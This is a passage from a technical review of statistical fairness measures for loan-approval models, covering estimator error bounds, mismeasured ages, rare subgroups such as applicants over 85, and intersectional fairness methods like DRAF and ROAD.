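Measures based on pairs of people don't need a window that shrinks as the sample grows, so they avoid the trade-off between blur and noise. Huang and Liu note that the sample distance covariance is known to be consistent. They wanted a result for small batches and proved that, for any tolerance ε,

P(|estimate − V²| > ε) ≤ C/n + n × C_ε × exp(−√(n/log n)).

The theorem applies if extreme values of both variables are very rare, as they are for scores and ages with a limited range. Huang and Liu don't give values for C and C_ε, so the theorem can't indicate even roughly what batch size a given accuracy requires, although they suggest that it does. Leaving out C_ε, the last term is 0.006 for 1,000 people but 0.43 for a batch of 200, so the bound may be uninformative at the batch sizes common in training. The theorem also applies only to fixed predictions, not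 to those of a model trained on the same batches.

In the theorem for conditional distance covariance, the error has an additional term proportional to h², where h is the bandwidth for the true outcome. There is smoothing error again because separation requires comparing people with similar outcomes.

Standard inequalities give an explicit error bound for HSIC when both kernels take values between 0 and 1, as Gaussian kernels do. Changing one person's record in a sample of n changes the square root of the estimated HSIC by at most 4/n. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that the square root is within 5.4/√n of its average with 95% probability, and this average is within about 1.4/√n of the true value. For 1,000 applicants, the total error in the square root is therefore at most about 0.22 with 95% probability.

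This bound holds for every distribution of ages and scores, but it is loose. For a population with the same mix of ages and scores as the four applicants in the earlier example, the square root of HSIC is about 0.25 with bandwidths of 10, so the permitted error is almost as large as the value. The actual error is usually much smaller, and a permutation test will often detect dependence that the bound is too loose to confirm.

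### Which estimators lack guarantees

Jiang and colleagues argue that HGR and mutual information are not reliable enough to rank models by fairness, because estimates based on bounds or neural networks are not guaranteed to be accurate. Three years later, Kong and colleagues still wrote that there was no known way to estimate HGR accurately for continuous attributes.

The criticism must be right in one sense, because no estimator of HGR can be accurate for every distribution. To see why, suppose scores are independent of age, and someone then writes each applicant's age into distant decimal places of her score, much as in the proof by Shah and Peters. HGR rises from 0 to 1, although no score has changed noticeably.

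But the same is true of GDP. Suppose a model approves applicants whose age in days is even and refuses the rest. The true GDP is 0.5, but in a sample of 1,000 applicants, nearly all of different ages, the decisions look random and a kernel estimate would be about 0.02. The theorem for GDP excludes such patterns by assuming that the average score changes smoothly with age. HSIC doesn't need this assumption, but with an ordinary bandwidth its true value for this model is close to zero, so even an accurate estimate would not reveal the pattern.

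A fair comparison therefore gives HGR similar assumptions, and the answer then depends on the estimator:

- The density method of Mary and colleagues is consistent under standard conditions, if the densities are smooth and never close to zero and the grid becomes finer as the sample grows. Smoothing over age and score together leaves fewer people in each window, so the squared error of each estimated density is of order n^(−2/3) instead of n^(−4/5).
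- The polynomial estimator of Giuliani and Lombardi depends only on averages of powers and products of age and score. With fixed degrees, these averages converge at the rate n^(−1/2), and so in general does the estimate. It converges to the highest correlation that polynomials of those degrees can reach, which may be well below HGR.
- The randomized dependence coefficient behaves in the same way once the auditor has fixed its random waves.
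- For neural estimators the criticism is fair. Flexible networks can fit noise, and nothing guarantees that training finds the best pair of functions. The neural estimators of mutual information have the same weakness.

Later work has answered the criticism mainly by replacing HGR with a restricted version that is easier to estimate. Even this version is noisy enough to affect an audit. With degree 5 for both age and score and a sample of 1,000 applicants, the estimate for a perfectly fair model averages about 0.11, and a lender with an HGR limit of 0.1 would fail it more often than not.

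### Models trained on the same data

Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, derive bounds for trained models from the amount of information a model contains about its training data. Let κ be an upper limit on the mutual information, in nats, between the trained model and the protected attributes and features in the training records. For two groups with population shares p₀ and p₁ and predictions between 0 and 1, the gap between the groups' average predictions in the training data differs from the population gap, on average, by at most

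(1/p₀ + 1/p₁) × √((κ + log 2)/(2n)).

For 1,000 applicants in two equal groups, the limit is 7.4 percentage points if the model contains no information about the training data, and 29 points if κ is 10 nats. Choosing one of a million candidate models can convey up to 13.8 nats of information about the training data, which raises the limit to 34 points.

Unlike the theorem for trained encoders, this bound has no unknown constant, but it requires a limit on κ. An ordinary neural network has no such limit, so the lender would have to impose one, for example by adding noise during training or compressing the model. If the lender reuses the same data to choose a penalty weight or when to stop training, the information from each step adds up. Making the model reveal little about applicants' ages is not enough, because it could still overfit their other features.

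A further theorem covers predictions and attributes with any finite number of values. Let m be the number of possible predictions multiplied by the number of attribute values. Zamani and colleagues compare each combination's share of the training data with its share of the population and add up the absolute differences. The average total is at most

m × √((κ + log 2)/(2n)).

Even with κ = 0, this limit quickly becomes useless as the lender divides age more finely. For approvals and refusals in ten age bands, m is 20 and the limit is 0.37. For a hundred bands the limit is 3.7, which is uninformative because the total can never exceed 2. With exact ages, m is infinite.

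The theorem converts this limit into one for mutual information. For the ten age bands and 1,000 applicants, the limit on the error is 2.4 nats, although an approval decision can have at most 0.69 nats of mutual information with any other variable. With a million applicants, the limit falls to 0.14 nats, which is still seven times the mutual information produced by a 20-point gap in approval rates between two equally sized groups.

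Part of this growth comes from the proof, which adds a separate worst-case limit for every combination. For a model chosen in advance, the total difference averages at most √(m/n), or 0.14 for the ten bands. But this limit also increases as the bands get narrower, because when ages 40 and 41 are treated as unrelated categories, data about one can't improve the estimate for the other. A guarantee for exact age requires assuming that people of similar age receive similar scores, as the GDP and EIPM theorems do.

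### Errors in the recorded ages

The results so far assume that the lender knows every applicant's age. The lender might instead have to estimate ages from other information, or some applicants might not give their age.

Random errors in recorded age usually make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose true ages are spread evenly from 18 to 90, and the errors in the lender's estimates of age have a standard deviation of about 10 years. The measured slope of score against age is then about 19% too small. Narrow patterns shrink much more. If approval rates are 30 points lower at the six ages from 60 to 65, the measured dip is about 7 points, because slightly less than a quarter of the people recorded as 60 to 65 are really that age. In general, errors that are unrelated to the score among people of the same true age can lower GDP, HGR and mutual information but never raise them.

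Errors related to the score can also create apparent dependence. If the lender guesses age from the length of an applicant's credit history, and its model uses the same history, the scores may depend on the guessed age more strongly than on the real one. Missing ages can have a similar effect. Suppose the lender approves 60 of every 100 older applicants and the same share of younger ones, but half of the older applicants it refuses have not given their age. The records then show 60 approvals among 80 older applicants, a rate of 75%, and a false 15-point advantage over younger applicants.

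Jiang and colleagues point out that privacy rules sometimes make only area averages available. If the lender knows only the average age in each neighbourhood, it can check whether scores depend on that average, but not whether the model treats older and younger people in the same neighbourhood differently.

If the lender has verified some ages, it can use the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one, to measure the uncertainty:

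1. Draw 1,000 applicants at random from the records, allowing repeats.
2. Using those with verified ages, fit a model that gives a range of probable ages for each person. Its inputs should include the applicant's score.
3. Give everyone else in the draw a random age from their own range.
4. Compute the dependence measure.
5. Repeat the whole procedure about 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

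Leaving the score out of step 2 would weaken any link between score and age that the other information doesn't explain, and so make the model look fairer. The method also assumes that applicants with verified ages resemble otherwise similar applicants without them. That assumption fails if people withhold their age for reasons related to age itself.

The bootstrap does not remove the upward bias of GDP, because each draw contains the chance gaps of the original sample and adds new ones. For the fair lender with ten age bands, the original estimate averages about 0.04 and the bootstrap estimates about 0.05, and the bootstrap range will almost always lie entirely above zero. The bootstrap can therefore be used to judge the size of a disparity that is clearly present, but not to decide whether there is one.

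## Rare subgroups

Suppose that 1% of the lender's applicants are over 85, and that the model approves 10% of them and 60% of everyone else. An applicant aged 88 is then one-sixth as likely to be approved as one aged 40. Yet the GDP is only 0.0099, because GDP averages over all applicants and hardly any of them are over 85. A model that approves 61% of the younger half of applicants and 59% of the older half, a difference few people would notice, has almost the same GDP, 0.010.

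### How the measures respond

The table compares these two models. The last column shows how each measure changes with the small group's share of the population, p, when the approval rates stay at 10% and 60%. GeDI is calculated for a population in which 990 of every 1,000 applicants are spread evenly over ages 18 to 85 and the other ten over ages 85 to 90. The other rows are based only on whether an applicant belongs to the group.

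| Measure | 1% of applicants, 50-point gap | Two halves, 2-point gap | Roughly proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.0099 | 0.010 | p |
| Pairwise disparity, 1 − φ | 0.0099 | 0.010 | p |
| GeDI, degree 1 (points per year of age) | 0.047 | 0.044 | p |
| DPVar | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | p |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0055 | 0.0002 | p |
| HGR | 0.10 | 0.02 | √p |
| Distance covariance, V² | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | p² |
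| HSIC, linear kernels | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | p² |
| Largest gap from the overall rate | 0.495 | 0.01 | Hardly changes |

GDP, GeDI, pairwise parity, HSIC and distance covariance don't distinguish between the two models. DPVar and mutual information are about 25 times as large for the model that harms the over-85s, and HGR is five times as large.

The formulas explain the difference. If D is the gap between two groups' approval rates, GDP is 2p(1 − p)D, so a gap 25 times as wide makes up for a group with a 25th of the weight. DPVar is p(1 − p)D², which gives a wide gap more than its proportional weight. (FairGroups maximises the same quantity when it chooses boundaries.) For yes-or-no decisions, HGR is the square root of DPVar divided by the standard deviation of the decisions:

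HGR = √(p(1 − p)) × D / √(a(1 − a)),

where a is the overall approval rate. Mutual information is close to p × 0.55 nats, where 0.55 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the over-85s' decisions to everyone else's. EIPM behaves like GDP: with two groups, it is 2p(1 − p) times the distance between their distributions.

HSIC and distance covariance shrink fastest as p falls. The joint distribution of age and decision differs from the one expected under independence by an amount proportional to p, and both measures square that difference. In this example, V² equals GDP squared. This calculation doesn't carry over directly to FairCOCCO's training penalty, which rescales the similarity tables first.

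Squaring matters most in training. Changing the scores of a small group adds little to the prediction loss, because the increase is proportional to p. Closing the group's gap also reduces a GDP penalty in proportion to p, so a weight λ large enough to close a gap for a large group will usually close it for a small one. With an HSIC or distance-covariance penalty, the reduction is proportional to p², while the increase in prediction loss is still proportional to p. The same λ can then leave the scores of the over-85s almost unchanged.

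### A measure can also overreact

Suppose the over-95s, 0.1% of applicants, all score exactly zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone else has a continuous score with a mean of 0.6 that doesn't depend on age. GDP is about 0.001, but HGR is 1, the highest possible value. Let f be 1 for applicants over 95 and 0 otherwise, and let g be 1 for scores of exactly zero and 0 otherwise. The two functions agree for every applicant, so their correlation is 1.

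HGR would also be 1 if the over-95s all scored exactly 0.6. Their average would be the same as everyone else's, but the score would still identify them because nobody else would have it. A high HGR can therefore come from a tiny group that suffers no obvious harm. Mutual information is less affected by tiny groups because it can't exceed the entropy of the group variable, which is 0.0079 nats when the group makes up 0.1% of applicants.

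The lender would probably never measure an HGR of 1. More than a third of random samples of 1,000 contain nobody over 95. Even with unlimited data, an estimator limited to certain functions would give a much lower value. If ages were spread evenly, the best degree-5 polynomial in age would have a correlation of only 0.19 with being in the oldest 0.1%, so the polynomial estimate of HGR could not exceed 0.19.

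### Ten people over 85

A sample of 1,000 applicants contains about ten over 85. If the model approves one of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for the group's true approval rate runs from 0.25% to 44.5%.

This interval is wide, but it excludes 60%. If the true rate were 60%, the chance of at most one approval in ten would be 0.17%. An auditor who had decided beforehand to check the over-85s could be fairly confident that they were worse off. But if the true rate were 40%, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference from 60% only 17% of the time. To estimate a true rate of 10% to within 5 points, she would need about 140 people over 85, and so about 14,000 applicants.

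Measures that cover all ages at once would probably miss even the severe harm. With 1,000 applicants and a fair model, a GDP estimate from ten age bands averages about 0.04, four times the true value for the model that harms the over-85s. A mutual information estimate from ten bands averages about 0.0045 nats for a fair model, compared with a true value of 0.0055 for the harmful model. The data contain evidence of the harm, but chance differences at other ages hide it.

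Kernel smoothing gives the noisiest estimates where applicants are rare, because the variance of the estimated average at age s is proportional to 1/(n × h × p(s)), where h is the bandwidth and p(s) is the density of applicants at that age. With the ages assumed for the table, the density of applicants over 85 is about a seventh of the density at younger ages, so the lender would need a window about seven times as wide, or 35 years instead of 5, to estimate their average as precisely.

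Even with a bandwidth of 5 years, a Gaussian kernel centred on age 88 draws about 84% of its weight from applicants under 85, because there are many more of them. The estimated approval rate at 88 would be about 52%, when the true rate is 10%. With a bandwidth of 1 year, nearly all of the weight comes from people over 85, but the estimate is about as noisy as an average over seven people.

The theorems assume that this difficulty doesn't arise. Jiang and colleagues' proof for bins assumes that every bin is equally full, and Kong and colleagues' theorem for EIPM assumes that no age is extremely rare. Kong and colleagues call their assumption very mild because attributes usually have a limited range, but the density can still approach zero near one end of that range, as the density of age does in most populations.

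A measure that gives rare groups more weight also gives more weight to their chance variation. Suppose a fair model approves each applicant independently with a probability of 60%, and an auditor checks 100 groups of ten applicants. There is a 71% chance that at least one group gets two approvals or fewer. An auditor who looks only at the worst group will therefore often see an approval rate of 20% or less, even though the model is fair.

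### Several attributes at once

Every additional protected attribute divides the groups further. Ten age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups and four income bands give 400 combinations, so the lender has an average of 2.5 people in each. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) says that many applications involve 10 to 20 protected attributes. Ten attributes produce 1,024 groups even if each has only two values.

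The Crimes dataset is an extreme case. In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 18 of the dataset's attributes binary, which allows 262,144 combinations. The 1,994 communities fall into 1,180 of them, and 1,175 of these each contain at most 1% of the data.

Checking each attribute separately avoids small groups but can miss unfairness in combinations of attributes, as with the lender that approves only young men and older women. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give the same example with race and gender. They call such patterns fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intended them.

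An auditor also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore require the auditor to choose in advance a class of groups defined only by protected attributes. One such class contains a group for every combination of attribute values. Another contains every group made up of the people whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds some threshold.

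### Weighting violations by group size

Kearns and colleagues limit the product α × β for every group in the class, where α is the group's share of the population and β is the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate.

The product is much easier to estimate than β alone. It equals the absolute difference between two quantities: the share of all applicants who are both in the group and approved, and the group's share times the overall approval rate. Both are computed from averages over the whole sample, so the error depends on the number of applicants, not the number in the group. With d yes-or-no attributes, a sample of order d/ε² is enough to estimate these averages to within ε for all 2^d groups.

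But multiplying by α makes the measure insensitive to small groups. For the over-85s, α × β is 0.01 × 0.495, or about 0.005, the same as for the older half in the model with the 2-point gap. A limit of 0.01 would never flag a group with less than 1% of the applicants, even if the model refused all of them.

The product α × β also shrinks when the auditor divides the same people into smaller groups. Kim and colleagues give an example with four groups of ten people, in which the model approves nine, nine, one and one. The first two groups share one value of an attribute and the last two share the other, so the approval rates for the two values are 90% and 10%. The product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for each value, but only 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 for each of the four groups.

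Searching the class for the worst group is a learning problem. The auditor looks for a rule, based on the protected attributes, that predicts the model's decisions better than a constant guess. If such a rule exists, the model treats the people the rule picks out differently from the rest. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to agnostic learning, which means finding a good rule in a class even when no rule fits the data perfectly. Agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case, even for combinations of attribute values. But the auditor can often find good rules with ordinary methods such as logistic regression and boosting.

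To train a fair model, they set up a game between a learner and an auditor. In the simpler of their two algorithms, the auditor looks for the group with the worst violation under the average of the learner's previous models. The learner then trains a new model based on the auditor's previous choices of group. The final classifier chooses at random among the learner's models. This algorithm converges only in the limit. The other algorithm adds random noise to the learner's choices and provably converges in a reasonable number of steps, but each step takes longer.

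Kearns and colleagues tested the simpler algorithm on Crimes. It approximately equalised false positive rates, the shares of actual negatives that the model wrongly labels positive, across all groups defined by a threshold on a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes, and the classifiers still had useful accuracy. Thresholds suit numerical attributes such as age. They can define the group "over 85", but they can define "aged 60 to 65" only if the auditor adds the square of age as another attribute.

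### Estimating the worst gap from single attributes

Molina and Loiseau object that weighting by group size allows very high unfairness for tiny groups, and so fails to protect minorities. Their own measure, u*, ignores size. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest group rate to the lowest, for whichever decision makes this value largest. For the over-85s, u* is log(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, and it would still be 1.79 if they were one applicant in a million.

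The lender can't estimate u* directly if some groups are empty. One remedy adds a small number of imaginary approvals and refusals to each group, but these can outweigh the real data. With one of each, a group of one refused applicant has an estimated approval rate of 33%, and an empty group has a rate of 50%, which makes it look harmless. In experiments with samples of 2,000, Molina and Loiseau found that the estimate depended mostly on the number of imaginary applicants and hardly at all on the true u*.

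One proposal is to estimate disparities between rare subgroups from single attributes, for which there are plenty of data. Suppose the approval rate is 60% for men and 50% for women, and 60% for younger applicants and 45% for older ones. Multiplying the two ratios, 1.2 and 1.33, gives an estimate that younger men have 1.6 times the approval rate of older women. This is equivalent to adding the differences in log approval rates for the separate attributes. The same calculation is done for refusal rates.

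The method is exact if the attributes are independent of one another, both in the whole population and among people who received the same decision. Molina and Loiseau admit that these conditions are too strong to expect. They are even stricter for yes-or-no decisions, where they can hold only if at most one attribute is related to the decision. Suppose approved applicants include a larger share of men and of young people than refused applicants. If sex and age are independent within each group, combining the groups creates a correlation between being male and being young, so sex and age can't also be independent in the whole population.

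When the conditions fail, a theorem gives an upper limit that holds for all but a share δ of comparisons. The limit is the sum of the single-attribute gaps plus

2√2 × s*/√δ,

where s* measures how far the attributes are from independence. With δ = 0.1, as in the experiments, even an s* of 0.1 adds 0.89 to the logarithm and so multiplies the permitted ratio by 2.4.

Each of these comparisons picks a decision at random and then two people who received it, so it never compares an approved person with a refused one. With the lender that approves all young men and older women and refuses everyone else, two approved people always come from groups with an approval rate of 100%, and two refused people from groups with a refusal rate of 100%. Every comparison therefore shows perfect equality, although u* is infinite. The harm to the over-85s would show up in only about 2% of comparisons, so with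 δ = 0.1 it would also count as zero.

Molina and Loiseau tested the method on 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census. These were too few to fill every combination of the protected attributes, so they used eight attributes at a time. The sum of the single-attribute gaps was reasonably close to u* on average, and it came closer when they merged related attributes as far as the data allowed. They describe the upper limits as not very effective. They tested only discrete attributes. For continuous attributes, they note that u* is infinite even for simple bell-shaped distributions, whereas a limit that leaves out a share δ stays finite.

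### Protecting only groups with enough data

A limited dataset can't guarantee fairness for every subgroup, so DRAF, the method of Kim and colleagues, protects a chosen list of groups: each group defined by one attribute, each group defined by a pair of attributes, and every combination of all the attributes that contains more than a share γ of the data.

Training then has four steps:

1. For each person, record +1 or −1 for every group on the list, depending on whether she belongs to it.
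2. Combine these numbers into a single one, using a set of weights.
3. Train the weights, together with a function of the model's prediction, so that the two resulting numbers match as closely as possible.
4. Adjust the model to make them match less well, while keeping its predictions accurate.

If the predictions contain no information about membership in any group, no choice of weights produces a good match. Kim and colleagues prove that, for every group on the list, the distance between the predictions for members and for everyone else in the training data is at most the quality of the best match. The method needs only one such function, regardless of the number of groups. Increasing the number of subgroups from 16 to 16,384 made the running time 27% longer.

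A second theorem shows why group size matters. The true distance exceeds the distance in the sample by at most a term for the complexity of the model plus

2B × √(2 log(2n|W|)/n_W).

Here B is the largest value the function can take, |W| is the number of groups, and n_W is the size of the smallest group (or of its complement, if that is smaller). The number of groups has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm. With 1,000 people, 100 groups, B = 1 and ten people in the smallest group, this term is 3.1. The distance can't exceed 2, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the over-85s.

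DRAF performed about as well as simpler penalties on Adult and on a Dutch census dataset, where most subgroups are large. On Crimes, it traded off accuracy and fairness better than a penalty on single attributes. It also beat a size-weighted penalty modelled on the work of Kearns and colleagues when fairness was measured on single attributes.

The results are limited evidence about rare groups, because the subgroup measure in these experiments is also the largest value of group share times gap. On Crimes, a group with at most 1% of the communities can't contribute more than 0.01, so any higher value comes from one of the five larger groups. The threshold γ was also very low on Crimes, at 0.1% of the data, or about two communities. It was chosen because it gave the best results on validation data, not because two communities are enough to estimate an approval rate.

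Kim and colleagues also compared each subgroup's gap under DRAF with its gap under a model trained without any penalty. DRAF consistently reduced the gap for large subgroups, and did so for medium-sized ones if γ was not too high. For the smallest subgroups, the gap either widened or changed by amounts scattered widely around zero, whatever the value of γ. Lowering the threshold to include a rare group in training therefore doesn't reliably help its members.

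All the protected attributes in these experiments, including age, were binary or categorical. The lender would have to choose age bands first, and a band narrow enough to isolate the over-85s might fall below the threshold.

### Local groups that nobody has named

In *On the Fairness ROAD*, Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2024) address the related problem that a model can treat men and women equally on average but unequally at particular ages. In an experiment on the Adult dataset, they trained a model to predict high earnings for equal shares of men and women. The remaining gap varied considerably between ten-year age bands and tended to be larger in bands with few people.

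Their method, ROAD, does not require anyone to specify the bands. As in other adversarial training, an adversary tries to guess each person's sex from the model's prediction. ROAD gives more weight to people whose sex the adversary guesses easily, since predictions there are probably unfair. In its simplest version, a person's weight is

exp(−loss/τ),

divided by the average of this quantity over everyone of the same sex. The loss is small when the adversary guesses well. If one woman has a loss of 0.2 and another has a loss of 0.7, the first gets 2.7 times as much weight when τ is 0.5, and 148 times as much when τ is 0.1. A low τ concentrates the effort on a few people, while a high one spreads it almost evenly, as in ordinary training. The setting therefore implicitly determines how small a group can be and still receive protection. The full version uses a neural network to set the weights,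 so that similar people get similar weights.

Grari and colleagues compared methods on three datasets by accuracy and by the largest gap in any local group, considering only models whose overall gap was below 5 percentage points. ROAD usually did better than the alternatives. On data about law students, with race as the protected attribute, they also defined the local groups by age and gender in twelve ways, and ROAD had a smaller worst gap than an ordinary adversarial model under nearly all of them. Both models had an accuracy of 60%, compared with 72% for a model with no fairness requirement.

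These experiments left out groups with fewer than 50 people because their gaps were too volatile to measure, so the lender's ten over-85s would not have appeared in the results. ROAD also requires a two-valued protected attribute, and it uses age only to define the groups within which men and women should be equal. If the model approved 10% of the men and 10% of the women over 85, ROAD would correct nothing.

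### Many people or the worst-off

Whether a measure should give the over-85s more weight than their share of applicants is partly an ethical question. Of 1,000 applicants, ten are over 85, and the model approves one of them. It would approve six at the overall rate, so the group loses about five loans. In the model with the 2-point gap, the approval rate for the 500 applicants in the older half is 1 point below the overall rate, so they also lose five loans. If every lost loan counts equally, the two models are equally unfair, as GDP implies.

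Molina and Loiseau argue for considering how many people an algorithm discriminates against. They suggest that an algorithm could be called fair to an extent if it discriminates against one person in a thousand, and that a company might compensate so few people directly. To them, it seems excessive to make predictions worse for everyone to protect a group the company almost never deals with. They add that this assessment should change if such people become more common among the company's clients.

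The strongest reason to reject this view is that each person over 85 loses about 50 percentage points of her chance of a loan, while each member of the older half loses 1 point. Someone refused because she is 88 has the same complaint whether there are ten people like her or ten thousand. Counting people can also make a model look fairer when it drives applicants away. If half of the over-85s stop applying because they expect a refusal, GDP falls by half, although the model treats those who remain no better.

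The alternative is to judge a model by its worst-off group. *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification* (Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) connects this approach with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. The approach also avoids a defect of parity. The lender could bring GDP to zero by approving only 10% of applicants at every age, which would help no one over 85. A measure based on the worst-off group would show no improvement. However, maximising the lowest approval rate would lead the lender to approve everyone, so researchers usually minimise the worst group's error rate instead.

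The worst-off group is hard to identify. If groups are defined narrowly enough, it is a single applicant, and in a small sample a group may look worst off only by chance. Barrainkua and colleagues say that existing methods for improving worst-case performance tend to overemphasize outliers. The resulting models can be less accurate than ordinary models, both overall and for individual groups. The method they propose limits how far the worst case may depart from the data.

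For a measure between the average gap and the largest gap, the lender could raise each applicant's gap to a power q, average the results and take the q-th root. With q = 1 this is GDP, with q = 2 it is the square root of DPVar, and as q grows it approaches the largest gap. For the model that harms the over-85s, the values are 0.0099 at q = 1, 0.05 at q = 2 and 0.16 at q = 4. For the model with the 2-point gap, the value is 0.01 at every q. A higher q gives more weight to people with large losses, but it also magnifies chance gaps, so the lender needs more data to use it.

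We think severity should count for more than it does in GDP, at least for decisions as important as a loan. But we would not train a model on the worst gap among hundreds of tiny groups, because most of those gaps will be noise. The lender could instead name a few groups in advance, such as the over-85s, and report their approval rates with confidence intervals alongside a measure for the whole population. It could also narrow those intervals by combining several years of records. In the meantime, a loan officer could read all nine refused applications from people over 85.
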